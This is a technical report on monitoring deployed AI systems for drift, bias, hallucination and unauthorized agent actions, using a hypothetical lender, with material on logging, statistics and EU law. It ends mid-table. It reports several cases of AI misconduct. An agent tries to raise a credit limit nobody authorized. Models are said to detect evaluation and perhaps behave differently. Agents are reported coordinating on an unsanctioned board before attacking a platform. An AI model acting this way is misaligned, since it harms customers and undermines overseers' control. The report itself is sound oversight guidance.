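# Detecting drift, bias, hallucination and unauthorized agent actions in deployed AI systems and routing them to human review

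## What a runtime event is and what happens to it

Runtime monitoring means watching a deployed AI system for signs that it is going wrong. Software teams have long monitored ordinary programs this way, but AI systems are harder to monitor because their faults often leave no visible trace. A credit model that has lost accuracy still returns scores in the usual format, and an invented fee in a chatbot's answer looks like a real one.

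A *runtime event* is a recorded sign that a deployed AI system may have behaved in an unexpected or unauthorized way. A *detector* is anything that raises such an event, such as a fixed rule, a statistical test, a second model or a person (including a customer who complains). Many detectors compare current behaviour with a *baseline*, meaning data or behaviour fixed at a stated date. Many events turn out on inspection to be false alarms.

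### One lender, four events

A hypothetical lender uses three AI systems. A credit-scoring model handles 20,000 applications a month. A customer assistant uses the lender's documents to answer 100,000 questions a day. An agent, a model that can act through software tools, changes accounts and issues refunds. Four things go wrong at the lender in one spring.

- *Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its behaviour, or in the relation between its inputs and the right output. In March the lender starts to accept applications through a price-comparison website. By May 35% of applicants come from that site, against none in the January baseline. They are younger and have shorter credit histories than the people whose records trained the model.
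- *Bias* shows in adverse actions. An adverse action is a decision against a person, such as a refusal of credit (US credit law gives the term a precise meaning). In May the model approves 60% of applicants from the most approved group and 45% from another. The *approval ratio*, one group's approval rate divided by that of the most approved group, is 0.75.
- A *hallucinated output* is a statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. A customer asks whether she can postpone a payment, and the assistant answers that she can do so for 60 days without interest. No document of the lender's contains such an offer.
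- An *out-of-policy tool call* is an agent's attempt to use a tool, data or permission in a way its operator or user did not authorize. A customer asks for the refund of a $30 fee. The agent refunds it and then tries to raise the customer's credit limit, which nobody asked for or allowed.

### What one case can show

A person can judge a hallucinated answer or a forbidden tool call by opening that one case, but drift and bias appear only across many cases. Most of the differences in how the lender has to handle these events follow from this.

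Suppose the group with the 45% approval rate sent in 4,000 of May's applications. The model approved 1,800 of them and refused 2,200. At the other group's rate it would have approved 2,400, so the gap amounts to 600 refusals. A reviewer who opens all 2,200 files will find a plausible reason for nearly every refusal, such as a thin credit history or high debt, and nothing that distinguishes the 600. She also can't tell from the files whether the gap is unfair, because the groups may differ in income or debt, and checking that requires comparing the groups. Reading individual applications wouldn't reveal the drift event either, because an application from a 23-year-old with a short credit history is ordinary and only the share of such applications has changed.

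By contrast, someone with the lender's documents can check within minutes whether they support the answer about postponed payments. This tests the answer's *groundedness*, which is whether the supplied source text supports each claim in an output.

An event about many cases also tends to come late, because the detector needs enough cases to tell a real difference from chance. By the time the lender computes May's approval ratio, it has already sent out the refusals. A single-case detector can fire within seconds, and for a tool call it can fire before the action takes effect. But because it judges every answer and every call separately, it can produce a large number of events.

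Logs of individual incidents are poorly suited to capturing aggregate harm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this among the gaps in current practice. It cites earlier researchers who asked how an incident-reporting system can capture harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level".

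The two kinds overlap. A single refusal letter that gives a protected trait as its reason would prove bias. An agent with a $100 refund limit might pay one customer eleven refunds of $95, each within the limit. The rate of individual hallucinations can also drift after a model update. So the lender needs some aggregate statistics on its assistant and its agent in addition to the case-by-case checks.

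### From detection to closure

No common standard defines the states an event passes through. The lender uses those below. The right-hand column matters most because it prevents any one person from raising, repairing and closing an event alone.

| State | What has happened | Who may move the event on |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | A detector has recorded a sign | The triage analyst on duty |
| Triaged | The analyst has decided how serious the event is, who must look at it and by when | The analyst, who escalates it or closes it as a false flag |
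| Escalated | Someone with more authority or expertise has taken it over | The system's owner, the manager answerable for that system |
| Contained | Further harm has stopped, though the cause may still be unknown | The system's owner, after a repair |
| Corrected | Engineers have repaired the fault and the lender has made good the harm | A reviewer who took no part in the repair |
| Closed | The reviewer has confirmed that the repair works | Anyone with new evidence, who may reopen it |
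| Accepted and monitored | A named executive has recorded a decision to go on operating with a stated *residual risk*, the risk that remains after mitigation | The executive, or a breach of the agreed limit, which reopens it |

The answer about postponed payments goes through these states. On a Tuesday at 10:14, a groundedness detector compares the answer with the document passages the assistant received, finds no support for it, and records an event that includes the question, the answer and the passages. At 10:40 the triage analyst reads the event and confirms the fault. A customer who relies on the answer will owe interest she did not expect. The analyst searches for similar questions and finds that 340 customers have received the same answer since Friday. She doesn't have the authority to handle a mistake on that scale, so she escalates it to the assistant's owner and the compliance department.

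At 11:30 the owner switches off answers about postponed payments and sends those questions to staff. Nobody knows the cause yet, but containment doesn't require knowing it. By evening an engineer has found that Friday's software update cut long documents short, so the passage on interest no longer reached the model. She restores the full documents, which repairs the assistant. Correction also means writing to the 340 customers and cancelling any interest they incurred by relying on the answer. A second reviewer then puts the 340 questions to the assistant again.

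If all the answers are now right, the reviewer closes the event. If three are still wrong and the engineers see no quick fix, the lender can keep the topic switched off, or switch it back on and accept a small error rate. Accepting the errors requires a *risk acceptance* by a named executive, not the engineer or the reviewer, with an end date and an error rate above which the event reopens.

Other events take the steps in a different order. If a permission check blocks the agent's attempt to raise a credit limit, the event is already contained when the analyst first sees it, and her job is to find out why the agent tried. The bias event is much harder to contain, because switching off the scoring model also stops the lending. It is sensible to let more people stop a system than restart it. The lender's triage analyst may switch off a topic on her own if harm is continuing, but only the owner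 may switch it back on.

### Why most flags are false

Most events at the lender never get past triage. The reason is arithmetic, and it applies to any detector that looks for something rare.

Three numbers describe a detector. *Recall* is the share of real faults that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of sound cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real faults. Say that 0.5% of the assistant's 100,000 daily answers are faulty, and that the detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. One day then looks like this:

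| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Sound answers | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,390 | 97,610 | 100,000 |

Precision is 400 out of 2,390, or about 17%. Somebody has to read roughly six flagged answers to find one real fault, which largely determines how many reviewers the lender needs. The detector isn't especially bad. Sound answers outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on the sound ones swamps the real finds. With $p$ for the share of faulty cases (the *base rate*), $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate:

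$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Perfect recall would raise precision only to 20% here, while cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 67%. Precision depends just as much on the base rate. On a test set in which half of the answers are faulty, the same detector has a precision of about 98%, so precision on such a test is almost useless for predicting precision in use. A buyer should ask for recall and the false positive rate separately, then calculate precision with the base rate of their own system, though recall and the false positive rate can also change when the kinds of cases change.

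Reviewing flagged answers will not reveal the 100 missed faults. The lender can estimate their number only from an *audit sample*, a random selection of unflagged answers that people then check. With 100 faults among 97,610 unflagged answers, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one, so a usable estimate requires a large sample or smaller samples collected over a long time.

### Why tests before release do not suffice

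Some faults are so rare that a test is likely to miss them. If one answer in 10,000 contains a particular fault, a test of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing it. In use, the assistant would produce it ten times a day. A test of 30,000 answers would have about a 95% chance of catching it. But no test in January, however large, could have included the applicants who came through the price-comparison website in March.

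Rao and colleagues give further reasons to monitor deployed systems. Developers mostly run their tests in controlled settings, which can't reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee passing it again. The researchers add that some models have turned out to detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. The case for monitoring doesn't depend on that suspicion.

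Agents stretch testing further. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, describe five mismatches between what classical software tests assume and how agents work. In terms of the lender's agent:

- Two identical requests can lead to two different sequences of tool calls.
- The account lookup and the refund tool can each pass their own tests, and the agent can still combine them wrongly.
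- An instruction such as "escalate appropriately" has no exact list of right outputs to test against.
- Customers and outside services respond in ways that a test environment does not contain.
- Behaviour that was correct at release can change with the agent's memory, with updates and with new ways of working.

Better tests can address part of this, for instance by checking whole sequences of actions instead of single components. They can't address changes after release, and there is little research on those. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, 105 mainly concern how agents behave in evaluations, and only 14 concern whether a validation remains valid over time. A single reviewer screened the papers. The study also counts papers without grading them, so the figures show which topics researchers have published on but little about how good the methods are.

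### What practitioners know so far

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 under the number AI 800-4, is a broad survey of how organizations monitor AI systems in use. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 specialists from US federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts and a larger one with 157 participants. (Those figures add up to 216, although the report puts the total at over 250.) The center also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops and the papers into six categories of monitoring:

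- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality?
- security: is it secure against attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it adhere to laws and directives?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

The lender's four events don't all fit neatly into these categories. Drift belongs to functionality. A hallucinated answer could count under functionality or human factors. Bias relates to compliance, but the workshop question about how to see whether certain groups suffer more adverse events is under large-scale impacts. A forbidden tool call could count under security or compliance. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and someone running a process would probably find them more useful as a checklist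 for gaps than as a way to sort events.

The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms are all still immature. Participants were unsure how to set baselines and the thresholds that should trigger a review, how often to monitor, and what to do with an anomaly once a detector has found one. Who is responsible for remedying an incident was also unresolved, although a process like the lender's can't start until that is decided. The report is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it collects opinions, from notes rather than recordings, and tests no method, so it gives no grounds for preferring one detector to another. Its literature review also stops at June 2025, before much of the recent work on agents.

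### Which laws require monitoring, and from when

In the European Union the duty comes from Article 72 of the AI Act. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems (broadly, the firms that develop them or market them under their own name) to set up and document a system for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Annex III includes creditworthiness assessment, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes, so the date for the lender's scoring model is 2 December 2027. Article 72 is not in the postponed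 sections, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are, so the monitoring duty probably has no practical effect before those dates either. A private lender's scoring model that is already in service by 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Some narrower duties already exist. Mirto and colleagues point to binding surveillance after release under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, and Rao and colleagues to continuous-monitoring requirements for US federal agencies in a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, but neither covers a private lender.

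## Recording enough to detect and reconstruct an event

The engineer traced the lender's wrong answers about postponed payments within a day because the event record included the passages the model had received. If the record had included only the document's name, she would have opened the full document, found the passage on interest, assumed the model had received it, and looked for the fault elsewhere.

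### What each record must hold

The table lists the fields a record needs, filled in for the agent's attempt to raise a customer's credit limit.

| Field | What a reviewer later asks | Entry for the agent's attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | Which other entries belong to this case, and in what order? | 14 May, 15:02:11 UTC; request 5512, tool call 2 of 2 |
| Model version | Has the model changed since the tests? | Supplier's version of 2 April |
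| Prompt and policy versions | Which instructions and rules applied? | Prompt 31, agent policy 12 |
| Input | What did the customer ask for? | "Please refund the $30 late fee" |
| Retrieved sources | What else did the model receive before it acted? | Account record; staff note of 3 February: "offer a higher limit if she complains about fees" |
| Output | What did the customer see? | "I have refunded your $30 fee" |
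| Tool call with arguments | What exactly did the agent try to do? | Set credit limit of customer 48213 from $2,000 to $3,000 |
| Identity and permissions in force | Which agent acted, and what could it do at that moment? | Refund agent 2 (owner: head of customer service); may read accounts and refund up to $100 |
| Authorization decision | What allowed or blocked the call, and under which rule? | Permission check blocked it under rule 7 of policy 12 |
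| Human decision | Who reviewed the event, and with what result? | Triage analyst, 15:20: real event, escalated to the agent's owner |
| Eventual outcome | Did anyone suffer harm? | Checked 15 May: fee refunded, limit unchanged |

The staff note is the analyst's best lead because it reached the model just before the call, but it isn't proof. Engineers can rerun the request several times each with and without the note, and compare how often the agent tries to raise the limit. The human decision and the outcome come later, so the lender adds them as new entries under the same request number and never overwrites old ones.

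Infosecurity Magazine recommends that a separate policy layer (software that checks each call against the rules) make and record the decision to authorize an agent's action, instead of leaving it to the model's reasoning. It also recommends recording the permissions in force when the agent acted, because a written policy of minimal access doesn't prove that the agent had minimal access that day. Messages from other agents should be recorded with the retrieved sources. The magazine cites an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 of them later attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Logs of each agent's tool calls alone would omit most of how that happened. All this is advice from the trade press and nobody has measured its effect, but the article suggests a simple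 test, which is to pick one consequential action that an agent took last week and try to explain it using only existing records.

A log needs to record ordinary activity as well as faults. The draft European logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), counts the absence of an expected change as an event. At the lender, that could be a missing staff approval for a large refund, which an analyst can only notice if the system records ordinary approvals. The lender also needs to keep answers so that it can draw audit samples from them.

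### Fixing a baseline

A usable baseline consists of the data (or counts made from it), the dates it covers, the model and prompt versions in use, any filters, and the name of the person who approved it. The lender uses January's applications as the baseline for its scoring model.

Using the model's test data instead would be a mistake. That data comes from past borrowers, because only they have a repayment history, while current applicants include many people whom the lender will refuse. The two groups differ from the start, so a drift detector would raise an event even though nothing had changed. For the assistant, the detector can miss a real problem, because if half the answers in a test set are deliberately faulty, almost any fault rate in use looks like an improvement. Comparing test data with real use once, at release, is still useful for judging whether the test results are likely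 to carry over.

Using an unusual month as the baseline causes a similar problem. Many people borrow before the holidays, so every ordinary month could look like drift when compared with December. A month that contained an undetected fault is a worse baseline, because the same fault will later look normal. Before adopting January as the baseline, the lender should compare it with the previous twelve months, then run the detector on past months in which nothing is known to have changed and count the events it falsely reports.

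The hardest error to notice is a baseline that updates itself. Suppose the price-comparison website supplies 12% of applications in March, 24% in April and 35% in May, and a detector raises an event when any channel's share moves by 15 percentage points. If the detector compares each month with January, it fires in April. If it compares each month with the previous one, it never fires, because the increases are 12, 12 and 11 points. Month-on-month comparison catches sudden breaks well, such as a failed data feed, so the lender should run it alongside the fixed baseline. The lender should replace the fixed baseline only with a reason and a named approver, after any open drift event has closed, and should keep the old baseline on file.

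### Estimating what the detectors miss

The assistant's detector flags 2,390 answers on a typical day, and reviewers confirm that 400 are faulty. To estimate how many faulty answers the detector missed, they also check a random sample of 2,000 of the 97,610 unflagged answers and find 2 faulty ones.

$$\text{missed} \approx \frac{2}{2{,}000} \times 97{,}610 \approx 98 \qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{400}{400 + 98} \approx 80\%$$

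Two faults are too few for a precise estimate, since another sample of 2,000 could easily have contained none or four. The exact 95% interval for 2 in 2,000 runs from 0.012% to 0.36%, or between about 12 and 350 missed faults a day. The detector's recall, the share of faults it catches, could therefore be anywhere from 53% to 97%. Even a sample with no faults would have been consistent with up to about 180 missed faults a day.

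More checks narrow the range, here on the assumption that faults keep turning up at the same rate:

| Answers checked | Faults found | Missed per day (95% interval) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one day) | 2 | 12 to 350 | 53% to 97% |
| 10,000 (five days) | 10 | 47 to 180 | 69% to 90% |
| 40,000 (twenty days) | 40 | 70 to 133 | 75% to 85% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many checks. At two minutes an answer, 2,000 checks take 67 hours, or about a day's work for nine people. Checks from different days can be pooled only if the fault rate stays the same, so the count has to start again after a model update.

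Risk weighting gives a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. Suppose that 10,000 of the unflagged answers state a sum, a rate or a deadline, and that most missed faults are among them. Each day the reviewers check 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 87,610. After twenty days they have found 180 faults in the risky group and 2 in the rest. Scaling each count to its own group gives 90 plus 9, or about 99 missed faults a day. The interval is roughly 84 to 126 (recall 76% to 83%), compared with 70 to 133 for a plain random sample of the same size. But applying the pooled rate of 182 in 40,000 to all unflagged answers would give 444 a day, more than four times too many. Each record therefore needs to include the probability that the system would select that case for review.

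Weighting doesn't help on a single day, because even if reviewers find no faults in 1,000 answers from the larger group, that group could still contain about 320 missed faults. If the lender stopped checking that group altogether, it would never learn if its guess about where the risk lies was wrong. These intervals also do not account for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers overlook one fault in five, the true number of missed faults is a quarter higher than the estimate.

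A reviewer cannot tell on the day whether the scoring model was right to approve a loan, because loans often go bad only after a year or more. Missed early payments give a quicker but rougher signal. The lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it could approve a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off and track their repayments, which would cost money. Until the outcome of a decision is known, it should be recorded as "unknown", since an empty field is easy to mistake for "no harm".

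### Scattered logs, privacy and cost

Much of a record starts out in somebody else's system. The agent's model runs at a supplier, refunds go through a payment system, and staff approve exceptions in a ticketing tool. Rao and colleagues' NIST report lists logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges of monitoring, along with poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents. The practical remedy is a single request number that every system stores, plus synchronized clocks. The lender should also write its own entry whenever it sends something to a supplier or gets something back. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, points out that an AI system often outlives the contract for the service that logs it, which makes "our vendor logs it for us" a weak answer to a regulator. (The company has an interest in the point, but it is right.)

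Storage is a small part of the cost, because at 20 kilobytes per answer, including the retrieved passages, the assistant produces only 2 gigabytes a day. Protecting and reading the records costs far more. The full text is also a privacy risk, because customers type in account numbers and details of illnesses and family troubles. One reasonable compromise is to mask account numbers, replace names with codes, and keep the text for a year in a store that few people can open. After that, the lender would keep only versions, decisions and outcomes, so it could still count old events but couldn't check what the assistant told a customer fourteen months ago.

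Bias monitoring raises privacy law issues more directly, because computing an approval ratio requires knowing who belongs to which group. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act widens the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. That legal basis previously covered providers of high-risk systems and now extends to deployers (organizations that use a system under their own authority) and to other AI systems. The use must remain exceptional and strictly necessary, with the same safeguards as before. The lender would do well to store group membership apart from the application files and give only the people who run the bias tests access to both.

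Dussert (2026) argues in *Who judges the judges?* that sending logs to an outside model for checking may itself breach the data rules the check is meant to enforce. European data protection law allows outside processors under suitable contracts and safeguards, so Dussert's conclusion that the checking model must run on the organization's own machines is too strict as a general rule. But the lender needs to settle whether it can lawfully use an outside model before sending customer conversations to one.

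### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Like the other high-risk duties, it applies to credit scoring from December 2027. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring after release, and the deployer's monitoring in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, suggests that one log of the model's inferences can serve all three purposes, with data versions and run numbers added so engineers can trace a fault back to the training data.

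The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for providers. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, so their retention period may be longer. The assistant and the refund agent probably fall outside these articles, unless the agent begins to assess creditworthiness.

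Six months is too short for the scoring model, whose errors can take a year or more to surface. For irreversible harm, CEN's draft has a better rule, which requires keeping records until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

### Standards for logs and traces

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that two related standards were not yet final in June 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The European standard builds on the international one and matters more legally, because once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN's catalogue gives a publication date of May 2027, which would leave providers about six months before the duty applies.

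An earlier draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the triggers for logging into ordinary operation, automated monitoring (including bias and drift) and human oversight. It acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. It also requires documentation of what the system does when logging fails, for instance because memory is full. The lender's refund agent should stop if it can't write a log entry, while the assistant might continue for a few minutes.

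Many engineers look to OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names for monitoring data, for a record format. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the record of a single call to a model, with separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded, which helps to reveal an unannounced substitution. But the instructions, input messages and output messages are all opt-in, with a warning that the messages are likely to contain personal data. A default record can therefore show that an answer used 180 tokens (the word fragments that models process) but omit the answer itself, which a reviewer needs to check groundedness.

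The conventions also have no model-call fields for the permissions in force or the authorization decision, so the lender has to add its own. They are still officially in development, and TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, advises adopting them without assuming the field names are final. Storing the conventions' version in every record keeps old logs readable after a field is renamed.

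## Detecting drift

Four kinds of change can make a deployed system less reliable. Some can be detected only with *outcome labels*, the later facts that show whether an output was right, such as whether a borrower repaid.

| What changes | Example at the lender | Visible without outcome labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | More applicants have short credit histories | Yes |
| How often an outcome occurs | A larger share of borrowers default | Only indirectly, under an assumption |
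| The relation between input and right answer | Rents rise, and people with the same credit files as before default more often | No |
| The system itself | A supplier updates the assistant's model, an engineer edits its prompt, or a server fault garbles its answers | Usually, through version records and test questions |

These changes can cause one another. If weaker applicants apply, defaults rise even though the model may still estimate each applicant's risk correctly. If rents rise, defaults rise because applicants are now riskier than the model estimates.

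A detector that monitors inputs can also fire when the applicants themselves haven't changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new credit provider then enters the market and looks up the whole population for its advertising. Everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's risk has changed. The statistics can't distinguish this from a real change in the applicants, so a person has to investigate.

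Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the open challenges in monitoring. For credit models, much of the difficulty comes from the long wait for labels.

### Measuring a change in inputs

Banks mostly use the *population stability index* (PSI). An analyst sorts applicants into bands and compares each band's current share, $p_i$, with its baseline share, $q_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

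Every term is positive whichever way the band moved, so rises and falls can't cancel out. Suppose the scores of the lender's applicants moved like this between January and May:

| Score band | January | May | Part of PSI | Part of chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 15% | 0.020 | 500 |
| Low | 20% | 25% | 0.011 | 250 |
| Middle | 40% | 35% | 0.007 | 125 |
| High | 20% | 17% | 0.005 | 90 |
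| Highest | 10% | 8% | 0.004 | 80 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.047 | 1,045 |

By the usual rule, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. The lender's population counts as stable by this rule. The last column is a chi-square test, which multiplies the number of applications (20,000) by the sum of $(p_i-q_i)^2/q_i$. With five bands, the total would exceed 9.5 by chance only one time in twenty. The lender's total is 1,045, which is overwhelming evidence that the population has changed.

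The two results are compatible because the PSI measures how large the change is, while the chi-square test measures how hard it is to explain as chance. The chi-square result therefore also depends on the number of cases. The same percentages among 100 applicants would give a chi-square of about 5, well within the range of chance.

The PSI thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 come from an example that Lewis published in 1994, according to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023). Banks apply them regardless of sample size and, according to *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018), without reference to error rates. In small samples this causes false alarms. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 applicants in ten bands with no real change, the PSI still reached 0.25 in about 24% of runs. With 500 applicants and a moderate real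 change, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of runs. They count this as a failure of the threshold too, but the simulated change had a true index of 0.1, so the PSI of a large sample should stay below 0.25. The result shows that the 0.25 threshold misses moderate changes, but it isn't evidence that the index mismeasures them.

Potgieter and colleagues propose a better test, which checks whether any band has moved by more than a tolerance the bank chose beforehand. The test accounts for sample size, so a large bank no longer gets an alarm for a trivial change. May's shift exceeds a tolerance of 3 percentage points per band but not one of 5.

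The lender can choose the tolerance by estimating how much a shift would raise defaults. If applicants in the five bands have defaulted at rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%, January's mix implies a default rate of 6.5% and May's implies 7.7%. May's population counts as stable under the usual rule, but it would produce 18% more defaults if the lender approved everyone. This assumes that the default rate within each band has stayed the same. Neither the PSI nor the chi-square test can show whether it has, so neither shows whether the model has become less accurate.

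The lender should also test each input separately. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that two inputs can move in opposite directions, one making applicants look riskier and the other safer, and leave the average predicted risk unchanged. The PSI can't be calculated for the price-comparison website because the formula divides by the channel's January share, which was zero. A simple rule that raises an event when a new category appears would have detected the channel in March.

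### Adding up small changes

A small, lasting rise can stay hidden for weeks in ordinary daily variation. The *cumulative sum chart* (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until chance no longer explains them well. The lender could use it on the daily share of applications in the lowest score band:

1. Take the mean and the usual variation from the baseline. In January the share averaged 10%, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the daily variation) of 1.2 points.
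2. Choose the smallest rise worth catching, here 1.2 points, and set the allowance $k$ to half of it, 0.6 points.
3. Each day, add the day's share minus 10.6 to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an event when the total exceeds a limit $h$, here 6 points.

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's share and $\mu_0$ the baseline mean. Eight days might look like this:

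| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in lowest band (%) | 10.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Running total | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The chart raises an alert on day 8. A rule that requires a single day above 13.6% (three standard deviations above the mean) would not have raised one.

A lower limit catches a real change sooner but raises more false alarms. A standard approximation, which assumes that the days are independent and vary in the usual bell-shaped way, gives these averages:

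| Limit $h$ | Days between false alarms | Days to catch a rise of 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 119 | 6 |
| 4.8 | 338 | 8 |
| 6.0 | 938 | 10 |

The single-day rule gives a false alarm about once every 741 days but takes 44 days on average to detect the same rise, so the chart is much better for small, lasting changes. For a jump to 15%, the difference hardly matters because either method would detect it within a day or two.

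Real data rarely meets the assumption that days are independent. If weekend applicants score lower than weekday ones, the total will climb every weekend, so the lender should compare Saturdays with Saturdays or use weekly figures. False alarms also become more frequent as charts are added. Fifty charts, each with a limit of 6, would together raise one about every 19 days.

### Tests that stay valid under daily checking

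An ordinary significance test controls the chance of a false alarm for one look at the data, but a monitoring dashboard repeats the test continually as data accumulates. If an analyst repeats a 5% test this way and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five looks and 25% after twenty, and a false alarm becomes almost certain with enough looks.

Some tests stay valid however often anyone checks them, and the simplest works like a bet against the baseline. Start with a stake of 1 and bet that the share of low-band applications has risen from 10% to 15%. Each low-band application multiplies the stake by 1.5 (15% divided by 10%), and every other application multiplies it by 0.944 (85% divided by 90%). If the share is still 10%, the average multiplier is

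$$0.10 \times 1.5 + 0.90 \times 0.944 = 1$$

so the bet is fair and the stake has no tendency to grow. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 to one in twenty. The analyst can check after every application and stop whenever she likes.

If the share has risen to 15%, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 245 applications, which is less than half a day's volume. If it has risen only to 11.2%, the stake tends to shrink and the test will probably never signal drift. The usual remedy is to split the stake among bets on changes of different sizes.

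The betting test is also slow to detect a change after a long quiet period. The stake shrinks while nothing is wrong, and after a stable month it is so close to zero that it would take about a month to recover once a change occurs. The lender can restart the test monthly and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each month. The CUSUM avoids the problem by resetting at zero, which makes it better for open-ended monitoring, but it controls only the average time between false alarms and gives no lifetime guarantee. The betting test suits a question with a start date, such as whether Friday's software update raised the assistant's fault rate.

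### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

A model's predicted probabilities can be used to estimate its accuracy. If it gives a borrower a 5% chance of default, the prediction that she will repay should be right 95% of the time. As soon as the lender makes May's loans, it can average these figures to get an expected accuracy. The predicted default rate of 7.7% above is the same kind of estimate.

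This works only while the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 5% of the people it assigns a 5% risk default. If higher rents raise defaults in every band by half, the true rate rises to 11.5% but the estimate stays at 7.7%. The calculation uses only the inputs and the model, so a change in how inputs relate to outcomes does not affect the estimate.

Another method uses old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble current applicants. It relies on the same assumption. It also needs enough similar old cases, and the lender may have few for people who came through the price-comparison website.

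For the assistant, the lender can estimate the share of faulty answers from the share that the detector flags. With $q$ for the flagged share, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate:

$$\text{faulty share} = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

On a normal day the detector flags 2.39% of answers. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, the formula gives a fault rate of 0.5%. If flags rise to 3.17%, the formula gives 1.5%, three times as many faults. But the false positive rate may instead have risen from 2% to 2.8%, perhaps because customers have started to ask longer questions. That would produce about the same number of flags with no extra faults. Reviewers can distinguish the two cases by reading 100 flagged answers. About 38 would be faulty if faults had tripled, and about 13 if the false positive rate had risen.

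EuroSCORE, a model that hospitals in many countries used to predict the risk of death after heart surgery, lost calibration after it was deployed. It was built from patients treated in 1995. In *EuroSCORE II*, Nashef and colleagues (2012) applied it to 22,381 patients who had major heart surgery in 2010. The logistic version predicted that 7.57% would die, and 3.9% did. Better surgery and care probably explain much of the gap, since patients with the same risk factors had become more likely to survive. The 2010 data also came from a wider range of countries, so the gap isn't purely an effect of time.

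The 2010 patients were also slightly older on average than the 1995 patients. Age raises predicted risk, so an estimate based only on inputs could have indicated rising mortality when actual mortality had fallen. Only the recorded deaths could show the model's error. The lender's closest equivalent is missed early payments, tracked by score band.

### Changes in the system itself

The lender's assistant depends on a supplier's model, and a fault there can lower quality without any change in customers or documents. The best public account of such faults is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traced complaints from August and early September 2025 to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs them:

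| Fault | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September and fully rolled out by 18 September | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
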